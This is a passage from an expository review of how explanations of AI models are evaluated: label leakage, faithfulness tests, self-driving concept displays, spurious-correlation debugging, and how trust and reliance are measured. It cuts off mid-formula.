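An explanation can help people predict a model's output without showing how the model works. For example, a method could tint a photograph red whenever the model's output is "wolf" and blue whenever it is "husky". Participants would learn what the colors mean within a few trials and predict every output, but they would not learn how the model distinguishes the two animals. Researchers call this problem label leakage. Subtracting participants' score without explanations does not solve it, because the tinted photographs would produce the largest possible gain.

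Explanations from real methods can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME's display includes the model's estimated probability for an output, which usually gives the output away. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which participants had to predict outputs for the same items whose explanations they were reading.

The usual safeguard is to separate training from testing. Participants see explanations while they learn about the model, and then predict its outputs for new inputs without explanations. Explanations can then help only by teaching participants something that applies to new inputs, which a colour code does not do. Hase and Bansal's forward test worked this way. Their counterfactual test kept the explanation on the screen, but the explanation was for an output participants had already seen, and they had to predict the output for an edited input, which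 had an even chance of being different. The participant instructions in *VisionLogic* (2025), a more recent study of image models, also describe showing explanations only during training, with a control group that never sees any.

Separation makes the task partly a test of memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to retain what they had learned. In the wine and mushroom study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who had learned a decision tree for mushrooms correctly predicted 78.7% of the outputs with the tree in view and 63.9% without it. That difference is not the gain defined above, since the same people had studied the tree before both kinds of trial. Hiding numerical-weight explanations made no significant difference, so testing from memory may favour some formats over others.

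When the explanation has to stay with the test item, leakage can be corrected for statistically instead. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes sorting the items by whether the explanation leaks, meaning that the output can be guessed from the explanation alone, then calculating the gain within each group and averaging the two results. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and produce a gain of 30 points, while the other 20 produce a gain of 2. The ordinary average is 24.4 points and the adjusted one is 16. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging solves the problem, and in this example 15 of the 16 adjusted points still come from the leaking group. A good reason often implies the answer, though, and *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* itself says that leakage does not make an explanation bad.

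### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study with image models in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their three main experiments cover the 723 who passed the screening. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the model's output. In each experiment, six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method. A seventh group saw no heatmaps, and an eighth saw heatmaps computed without using the model, to check whether colourful pictures alone made people pay more attention.

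Each person studied five pictures with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for seven new pictures shown without heatmaps. They did this three times and could look back at the pictures they had studied during the test. When the same people predict first without explanations and then with them, they may improve through practice alone. Using separate groups avoided this problem. Practice could have inflated the gains Hase and Bansal measured, though it can't explain why most of them were small.

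Colin and colleagues divide people's accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, then summarise this ratio over the three rounds in a score called Utility. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The same gain raises the ratio more on a harder task, since ten extra percentage points give 1.20 from a starting point of 50% but only 1.125 from 80%.

The results varied greatly between the three tasks:

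- **Wolves and huskies.** The model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people without heatmaps predicted 62.9% of its outputs, and people who had trained with a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84.1%. Grad-CAM's Utility was 1.34, and two other methods were also significantly better than no explanation.
- **Leaves.** The model distinguished two plant families that laypeople could not tell apart by leaf shape. Three methods helped significantly, with Utility scores between 1.11 and 1.13. The best was a simple method called Saliency, which had been among the worst on wolves.
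- **Foxes.** The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped, and the highest Utility was 1.00.

The heatmaps that ignored the model scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so extra attention does not explain the successes.

Colin and colleagues think that heatmaps fail on foxes because they show which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part. When the snow behind a wolf lights up, the viewer can see at once that the model is using the snow. If the ears light up on both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and Utility was lower where they looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, some other difference between the fox and wolf tasks could be responsible.

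### Following an explanation that is false

Even a large gain does not prove that the explanation describes the model correctly. Suppose the wolf model relies on snow but the heatmaps highlight the animal's muzzle. If almost every wolf in the test stands in snow, a person who looks for wolf-like muzzles will predict almost every output. Only a wolf on grass or a husky in the snow would reveal the error. Likewise, the loan officer could apply the three printed rules perfectly even if the bank's model did not follow them.

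Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse an explanation's faithfulness to the model with its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Ease of use, which they call readability, is a third property. A list of every number in a neural network would be faithful but unreadable, and a short, clear rule may be false.

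They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the silly ones, so they make better decisions. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A judge deciding how likely a defendant is to reoffend could do serious harm by taking such highlights for the model's real reasons.

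Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions can't establish faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing the words an explanation highlights with the passages people would have chosen can't establish it either. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, treats such agreement as evidence of plausibility only, since the model may have relied on other words.

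People's ratings of an explanation are also a poor guide to how much it helps them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. When the task was predicting incomes, Composite explanations averaged 5.1, the second-highest score, but improved participants' predictions by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, the researchers found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly predicted the output better.

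### Deleting the important parts

Since people can't judge faithfulness directly, researchers have developed automatic tests. The most common kind deletes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes.

Suppose a model gives the review "a slow start but a warm, funny film" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation ranks "warm" and "funny" highest. When a tester deletes both words and runs the model again, the probability falls by 0.55, to 0.35. When the tester keeps only those two words, it falls by just 0.05 from the original, to 0.85. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the first drop as the explanation's comprehensiveness and the second as its sufficiency. If the explanation is faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small.

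For images, the tester usually removes pixels in stages, starting with those ranked most important, and plots the model's score after each stage. A faster fall on this deletion curve means a better result. For the insertion curve, the tester starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so the score should rise quickly.

The main objection is that removing pixels produces a picture unlike those the model was trained on, so the model's score may fall even if the missing pixels were unimportant. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore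 survived, and the original model's accuracy fell mainly because the altered pictures were unlike its training data.

Their remedy, called remove and retrain, is to delete the pixels that a method ranks highest in every training and test picture, train new models on the altered pictures, and measure their accuracy. Because the new models were trained on pictures with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that those pixels carried information. Several popular methods, including simple gradient heatmaps, did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. Only certain methods that combine many noisy heatmaps did clearly better.

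Retraining has its own problem, because the test no longer examines the original model. Suppose a model identifies wolves by snow, and wolves also have distinctive ears. After the tester deletes the snow, a new model can learn to use the ears and still be accurate. The snow then looks unimportant, even though the original model depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that redundant clues are a difficulty, and they recommend measuring at several levels of deletion. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test also persistently favours blurry heatmaps.

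*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found a further problem with tests that skip retraining. It scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing the deleted pixels with different fills, such as black, noise or a local average. The ranking of the methods on the deletion test changed with the fill.

They proved that this can happen even with the simplest models. Consider a model whose output is 2*a* + 10*b*, with *a* = 8 and *b* = 1. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 16, and setting *b* to zero lowers it by 10, so the best explanation ranks *a* first. If the tester instead adds a random amount that averages 0.5, the output shifts by an average of 1 for *a* and 5 for *b*, so the best explanation ranks *b* first. Both rankings are true of the model, but they measure the effects of different changes, so which explanation scores best depends on how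 the tester changes the inputs.

Insertion rankings were more stable in Picard and colleagues' experiments, but most of the insertion score came from heavily altered pictures, so the original objection applies again. None of the usual replacements both removed information well and kept the pictures realistic. The researchers improved this trade-off by using the model itself to generate a replacement image that it treats as nearly empty. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out a limitation that even a perfect replacement would not fix, which is that deletion and insertion scores depend only on the model's output and don't constrain the hidden computation that produces it.

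These tests are still standard. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses insertion and deletion curves as its main measure, but also checks how much different replacements change the scores. Any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere, so it seems sensible to follow Jacovi and Goldberg's advice and ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample.

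### Do more faithful explanations help people predict?

Colin and colleagues compared their Utility scores with scores on the deletion test and found no sign that more faithful heatmaps were more useful. On the wolf and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Either faithfulness has little effect on how useful a heatmap is to people, or the deletion test measures faithfulness badly.

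Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the measurement problem by inventing the system, so they knew the true explanation. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line varied randomly, with bumps of a similar size. A heatmap marked the stretch that mattered. It stayed on the screen during the test but could not reveal the answer, because it showed only where to look, not whether to expect a peak or a valley.

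The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, and showed each version to a different group of people. After 20 practice trials with feedback, the groups correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the outputs, where guessing would give 50%. The 70% and 55% versions were clearly worse than the 100% version, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

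So faithfulness matters when people have nothing else to rely on, but it was far from enough. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed close to chance while others did very well. The less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number who did well. Some participants who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a good simulation score doesn't guarantee that someone could state the rule.

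Another approach is to build a model whose explanations are faithful by design. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) does this for bird identification. Most image models of this type mix information from the whole picture, so the evidence they credit to a wing may come from the head. The new model processes each part of the bird separately, then adds up the evidence from parts and pairs of parts. When the researchers removed a part, the effect on the output closely matched the importance the explanation gave it, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The best of six rival models reached 0.34.

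Their pilot study with 33 people is much weaker evidence that this helps anyone predict the model. Participants saw four explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought belonged to the true species. The researchers counted a choice as a successful simulation if it matched the model's output, which happened 51.5% of the time for the new model and 38.4% for Grad-CAM. But they didn't ask participants to predict the output, and they had no comparison group without explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations improved prediction. In a separate task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the model's output was correct. They did best with Grad-CAM, with a balanced accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 53.4% for the model that was faithful by design.

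## Do explanations help people foresee a system's mistakes?

Participants in the bird study who judged whether a single output was correct were doing a simple safety task. Narayanan and colleagues define a harder one, in which the person has to tell faulty outputs from sound ones before any harm occurs.

### What a safety study has to measure

A study of this task needs to measure both the hit rate, which is the share of the system's mistakes that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of its correct actions that the person flags. It also needs to record when the person acts, because a driver who recognises a bad turn after the car has made it is no safer.

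In a hypothetical test, a self-driving car makes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 20 are mistakes. A safety driver watches it first with no explanations, then with display A, which gives an alarming reason for almost every manoeuvre, and then with display B, which is more selective.

| | Mistakes flagged (of 20) | Correct manoeuvres flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 10 | 49 | 17% |
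| Display A | 18 | 882 | 2% |
| Display B | 16 | 49 | 25% |

A study that tested only the 20 mistakes would favour display A, with a hit rate of 90% against 80%. But with display A the driver also flags 90% of the correct manoeuvres. Only 2% of the flags are right, the same as the share of mistakes among all manoeuvres, so a flag doesn't indicate that a mistake is any more likely. The driver will either learn to ignore the display or keep braking for no reason, which is dangerous.

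Late flags can also cancel the benefit of display B. If 7 of its 16 correct flags come too late, the driver can prevent only 9 mistakes, fewer than the 10 a driver without a display could prevent by reacting in time.

Some studies ask people where a system fails, so general distrust of the system doesn't help them answer. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), the researchers removed part of a model's training data, which made its predictions unreliable for certain ranges of an input. Participants had to pick the range with a substantial error from six options. Someone who distrusts the model everywhere does no better than chance, which is one in six. The question does not test whether participants would notice an error in time to stop it.

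### Building concepts into a self-driving car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied the safety question using a real vehicle. They worked at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, and *Nature* published a later version of their preprint in September 2026.

The car's planner is a neural network that receives a description of the scene, including the map and other road users, and proposes several candidate paths. For each path *i*, it computes a list of numbers, *z*ᵢ, which a final layer *R* turns into a score, *r*ᵢ = *R*(*z*ᵢ). Paths that more closely resemble human driving score higher, and the car takes the path with the highest score. The network learned to do this from 80 hours of expert driving. A person can't interpret the numbers in *z*ᵢ.

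Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two new ones and called the result a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. The first layer, *C*, converts *z*ᵢ into probabilities for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, *R*′, computes the score from those probabilities alone, so that *r*′ᵢ = *R*′(*C*(*z*ᵢ)). The researchers trained *C* on scenes labeled by type of situation, and *R*′ to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the new planner's driving scores were within 1% of the original's.

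A dashboard shows the driver the concept probabilities as percentages. These are faithful in an important sense, because the choice of path depends only on them. But a concept may not match its name. On data held back from training, the classifier found an average of 77% of the scenes that carried a given label (recall), but an average of only 23% of the scenes it assigned to a concept carried that label (precision). So "close to cyclist" can accurately describe what the planner is acting on, but a driver who took it to mean that a cyclist was nearby would often be wrong. The display also can't show why the classifier assigned a scene to a concept.

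### Three stops

The road tests took place on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher on board.

In one location the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed the concept "close to another vehicle". The driver moved the car farther from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The concept's probability fell and the car drove off. This test used a parallel variant of CW-Net that is less faithful than the main design, so the display alone would have been weaker evidence, but moving the car tested the cause directly.

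Elsewhere, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, and its speed and the concept's probability changed in nearly the same way as before. The planner had misclassified the scene as one with a stopped vehicle ahead.

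The third case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, which would reassure most observers, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over several runs the driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds, which also kept the car slower afterwards. Later analysis showed that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist but that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner kept choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and a separate, rule-based safety system overrode it and stopped the car.

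The cyclist case comes closest to foresight, because the driver became more careful before anything had gone wrong. In the other two cases, the car had already stopped for no good reason, and the display helped explain why, which is still useful for predicting the next stop. Even with the cyclist, the low reading did not establish a fault, because the planner might have been stopping for the cyclist under some other concept. Only the later analysis ruled this out.

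These cases are hard to generalise from. Kenny and colleagues selected them as notable situations and had no comparison group of drivers who faced the same events without the display. The driver also had repeated runs to notice the cyclist reading, which a driver on a public road would not have. Tomov (2026) says in Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, so faults were probably easier to find than they would be in a finished product.

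### From one driver to 120 people

Kenny and colleagues followed the road tests with an online study of 120 people, which recreated the key events of all three cases. One group saw the CW-Net explanation, and a control group saw a generic explanation, so that both had something to read. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief (for example, that the cone had stopped the car).

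Average agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 without it. This difference of 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) is very large for a study of this type and is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The result shows that the explanations led people to give up a false belief, but not that they helped people foresee a mistake. Participants did not have to predict what the car would do next or decide whether to take over. The driver was wrong in all three cases, so the study could not measure false alarms. A display that made people doubt every belief about the car, including the correct ones, could have scored just as well. The generic explanation controls for the effect of reading something, but it doesn't rule out this possibility.

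According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the *Nature* version includes larger online studies with real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour. The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one study had 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another had 99 people. The second study compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, and the improvement extended to surprising events. These studies are much closer to what Narayanan and colleagues had in mind.

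But these participants could not intervene, because they were watching recordings made while a person drove. The project did not measure accidents, or compare how often and how early a large group of drivers took control with and without the display. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial version must avoid distracting them. Because the precision was 23%, the number of needless interventions also matters, but nobody has counted them yet.

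### Finding faults before release

An engineer who inspects a model before release has more time than a driver and can look at many outputs. Researchers usually test how well people do this by planting a fault in a model, so that they know the right answer, and asking people whether the model is fit for use.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's labels and one of three types of heatmap. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw a sound model, and others saw one of four problems:

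- The training data contained wrong labels.
- Part of the network had lost what it had learned, as can happen through a coding error.
- The photographs showed breeds that the model had never learned.
- The model relied on a **spurious correlation**, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as the background.

People rejected the models with the first three problems, but mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. For the model trained on wrong labels, the median rating was 1 or 2, depending on the heatmap. The heatmaps helped little, and a display with only the photographs and labels might have worked just as well.

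The spurious correlation is the harder test because a model that relies on it can label pictures correctly until the background changes. This model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, while the sound model's were 4, 4 and 3. Some people still recommended the flawed model. Most testers noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they didn't treat this as a firm reason to reject the model.

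In a separate computer test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on birds against the sky and dogs against bamboo. The model then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that had appeared against them in training, and the heatmaps highlighted the background. So a heatmap can reveal a fault, and a reader can see something odd in it, without reaching a clear decision. Adebayo and colleagues add that their testers may have relied on the labels because they knew about dogs. People without such knowledge might use the heatmaps more, although they would also know less about what a good heatmap should highlight.

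### When nobody says what to look for

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much it matters whether people know which fault to expect. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model.

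The study compared a heatmap method, SmoothGrad, with two other types of explanation. One, TCAV, scores how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has chosen. The other lists the training examples that most influenced the output. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
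| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People did not clearly reject the faulty model without a warning, whichever explanation they saw. When warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it.

People without a warning did slightly better than this summary suggests. All three explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the researchers report these results as statistically significant. With heatmaps and concept scores, the sound model stayed at 4, so people could tell the two models apart to some extent. The training examples lowered the sound model's rating by just as much as the faulty one's, which is a smaller version of the problem with display A. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company might well release a model with that rating.

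Concept scores succeed because the user has to choose each concept the method scores, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Someone who knows that tags may be a problem can therefore run exactly the right check, but other users have no reason to include tags among the concepts.

Heatmaps do not require such a choice, but the user still has to look at a picture that contains the spurious signal. If a tag appears on 2% of a hospital's X-rays and an engineer inspects 20 at random, the chance of seeing no tag is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues more generally that success depends heavily on which cases people examine. It also warns that researchers have not studied carefully enough how the faults they plant affect the results.

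A heatmap can highlight a feature that the model ignores. In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a model that relied on the tag, Guided Backprop scored 0.81, the best result on this task. But it also scored 0.61 for a sound model that ignored the tag, the strongest false alarm of any method. Plain gradient heatmaps scored 0.65 and 0.56 for the same two models. Concept scores were less prone to this error. Every method struggled when the spurious signal was a slight blur in the background.

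*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. It measures whether explanations from faulty models differ from those of sound models. Such a difference is necessary for detection but may not be enough, because an engineer usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison.

### Letting software search first

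Some recent work tries to automate the search for unknown faults. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a method for someone who has a finished image model and some test pictures, but no list of suspicious features. The method splits the network's internal activity into separate concepts, then uses the test pictures to score how likely each concept is to be spurious. A person can then start with a short list of candidates.

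An automated search can flag suspicious behaviour, but a person still has to judge it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual behaviour in a medical model may be a valid clinical rule that the model seldom needs. A specialist often has to inspect the cases by hand to tell such a rule from a spurious one. The task is extrinsic because it depends on the outside knowledge that person brings.

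The search is also unreliable so far. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reviews results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's internal activity into many simpler features. They have helped researchers find mislabelled examples and other defects in datasets, and show promise when the spurious feature is simple. But they often fail on data unlike the training data, where spurious correlations do the most damage.

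Auditors face a further difficulty if the organisation under review designs the explanations. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested how online participants responded to explanations of a biased model that contained one of three levels of "trust junk", meaning content that may raise trust without justifying it. The researchers also read participants' written comments to see whether they had noticed that the model discriminated by race or gender, or that the explanations were incomplete. The study concluded that the junk increased unjustified support for the model. The participants were not professional auditors, who might know to ask what an explanation leaves out.

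## How is trust measured, and when is more trust a good result?

In the trust task that Narayanan and colleagues defined, an explanation succeeds if it increases a person's confidence in the system. By that standard, the "trust junk" that won unjustified support for a discriminatory model succeeded. Narayanan and colleagues knew that more trust does not always lead to better decisions. They cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations raised trust but also caused overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the overreliance but lowered trust, so they would have looked worse in an evaluation that measured only trust.

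"Trust" can refer to what people say about a system, what they do with its output, or whether they have good grounds for trusting it. A loan officer who reports confidence in the bank's system expresses stated trust, which researchers measure with questionnaires. An officer who changes a decision to match the system's output relies on it, but a busy officer may do this even with a system they distrust because they have no time to check. Neither the questionnaire nor the decision shows whether the officer's confidence is based on how well the system works.

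### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes trust, the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, the system's ability to do what the user expects. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. If a developer builds an accurate model with an attractive interface, and a user trusts the model because of the interface, that trust is unwarranted even though the model is accurate. The user would trust the model just as much if it were less accurate.

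A user who trusts a model because its interface looks good may still trust it to the right degree. As *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, appropriate trust need not be warranted. The difference matters when conditions change, for example when an update makes the model less accurate but the interface looks as good as before.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* proposes measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and then measuring their trust again. Suppose that loan officers rate their trust at 4.2 out of 5, and the experimenter then makes the system less accurate. If the average falls to 2.5, much of the original trust was warranted, but if it only falls to 4.1, very little was. The officers need some way to notice the change, such as news of unpaid loans. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar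 comparison of sound and faulty dog-breed models, and the ratings of people who saw heatmaps without a warning depended only slightly on which model they saw.

An explanation can justify more trust in some of a model's outputs even when the model is no more accurate. The same paper describes a hypothetical model that is no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often for some kinds of case than for others. If such a model scores loan applicants and an explanation shows which groups it handles well, a loan officer can rely on it for those groups and ignore it for the rest.

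An explanation can also succeed by lowering trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. The paper includes this among the goals of explanation, but it would be a failure under Narayanan and colleagues' definition.

The paper adds that trust requires risk. People who already know the answer, or who lose nothing when the system is wrong, aren't depending on the system, so asking whether they trust it reveals little. The researchers examined seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for language models, and judged that only two or three involved both enough effort and enough potential harm for a study of trust.

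### Asking people how much they trust a system

Questionnaires range from a single statement to many. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) used seven, which participants rated from 1 to 5. They cover whether the system works well, is predictable, is reliable, is safe to rely on, is fast and outperforms a novice, and whether the participant likes using it for decisions.

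These qualities don't always go together, since a system can be fast and predictable but still wrong. None of the statements covers whether the participant can tell the system's good advice from its bad advice. The original scale had an eighth item, "I am wary of the AI", which Gao and colleagues dropped because earlier research found that the scale fitted the data better without it. The remaining statements are all favourable, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will get a high trust score.

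*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured trust with one statement. The 128 participants saw seven graphics that explained a model, such as heatmaps and charts of the most important inputs. They saw each graphic once on its own and once with a caption by a language model, and rated their trust in the explained model's prediction from 1 to 5. The captions raised the average from 3.76 to 4.01. The increase was about the same among the 75 people who passed every attention check.

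Nearly all of this increase was statistically associated with an increase in how well people felt they understood the model. But understanding was also self-rated, so the captions may have helped people understand the model or only made them feel that they did. Truss and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

The captions also did more than explain the graphics, because Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The caption for a heatmap that marked a suspected defect on a circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This improvement is a reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its output. The heatmap was one of the two graphics with the largest gains in trust, and the experiment can't show how much of that gain came from the accuracy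 figures. It also can't show whether the extra trust was warranted, because it didn't pair any graphic with a faulty version of the model.

### Ninety studies of explanation and trust

The small size of that increase fits the wider literature. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

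Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the variation between results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The narrow confidence interval describes only the average correlation, and their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in a given study could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

That average is also difficult to interpret for other reasons. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, so the average mostly describes stated trust. The studies also covered subjects ranging from data governance to interface design. And a correlation does not show which came first, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more generously.

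Explanations could work well and still produce a weak average, because they should raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, and the two effects could cancel out. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who say that interpretable models can create distrust as well as trust, and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". A more useful meta-analysis would separate systems that deserved trust from those that did not, but few studies vary how trustworthy the system is.

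Trust can also have little to do with the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a digital tool for tracking their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated its figures, but trusted it largely because they believed that researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

### Misleading explanations that raise trust

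In Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019), law students trusted a biased model far more when its explanation hid the bias. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime.

The researchers first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. The students' top choices were race and gender to exclude, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court to include. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted included. Its predictions were right about 83% of the time.

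They also wrote three sets of rules as explanations of this model. Each set gave the same output as the model in 97% to 99% of test cases. Forty-one of the original students then saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and answered yes or no to the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Answered yes |
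|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

The explanations could match the model's outputs so closely because other facts can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case in which two inputs always have the same value. The model uses only the second input and the explanation mentions only the first, but their predictions always agree. In real data, a postcode can partly stand in for a person's race.

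By the original definition of the trust task, explanation 3 was the best and explanation 2 was nearly useless. But only explanation 2 led students to the same verdict as the real rules. The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance.

The students applied a reasonable standard to false information. Their written comments show that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared. Giving people an explanation that matches what they already believe a good model should do is therefore an effective way to win their trust, whether or not the model works that way.

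Letting people question the model is one possible safeguard. The researchers gave the other six students an interactive tool that could show, for instance, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the group was so small.

### From agreement to appropriate reliance

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with questionnaires by recording what people do, but they also have to record whether the advice was right. In a code review study that illustrates why, Gao and colleagues asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to Python code, each with a recommendation from a language model. Participants saw three of the recommendations without reasons, three with a list of reasons, and three with the reasons plus detailed comments on particular lines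 of code.

Average stated trust was highest with the detailed comments (3.99 out of 5), followed by the reasons alone (3.77) and the bare recommendation (3.41). However, participants agreed with the recommendation most often when they saw the reasons alone (89%), followed by the detailed comments (77%) and the bare recommendation (67%). After a correction for multiple comparisons, trust was significantly higher with the detailed comments than with the bare recommendation, and agreement was significantly higher with the reasons alone than with the bare recommendation. The differences between the two kinds of explanation could be due to chance.

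Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed comments gave people more to object to, and that the extra disagreement may reflect better judgement. Every participant who questioned the model's reasoning in writing had seen the detailed version. But all nine recommendations matched what the software project had decided. By that standard, each disagreement was a mistake, and a participant who followed every recommendation without reading it would have got a perfect score. The experiment could not detect overreliance because the advice was never wrong.

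Agreement also overstates reliance when the person would have made the same decision anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore considers only cases where the person and the system disagree at first.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with both problems by having each person decide twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They then calculate two ratios:

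relative AI reliance = (initially wrong answers that the person corrects after right advice) ÷ (all initially wrong answers that receive right advice)

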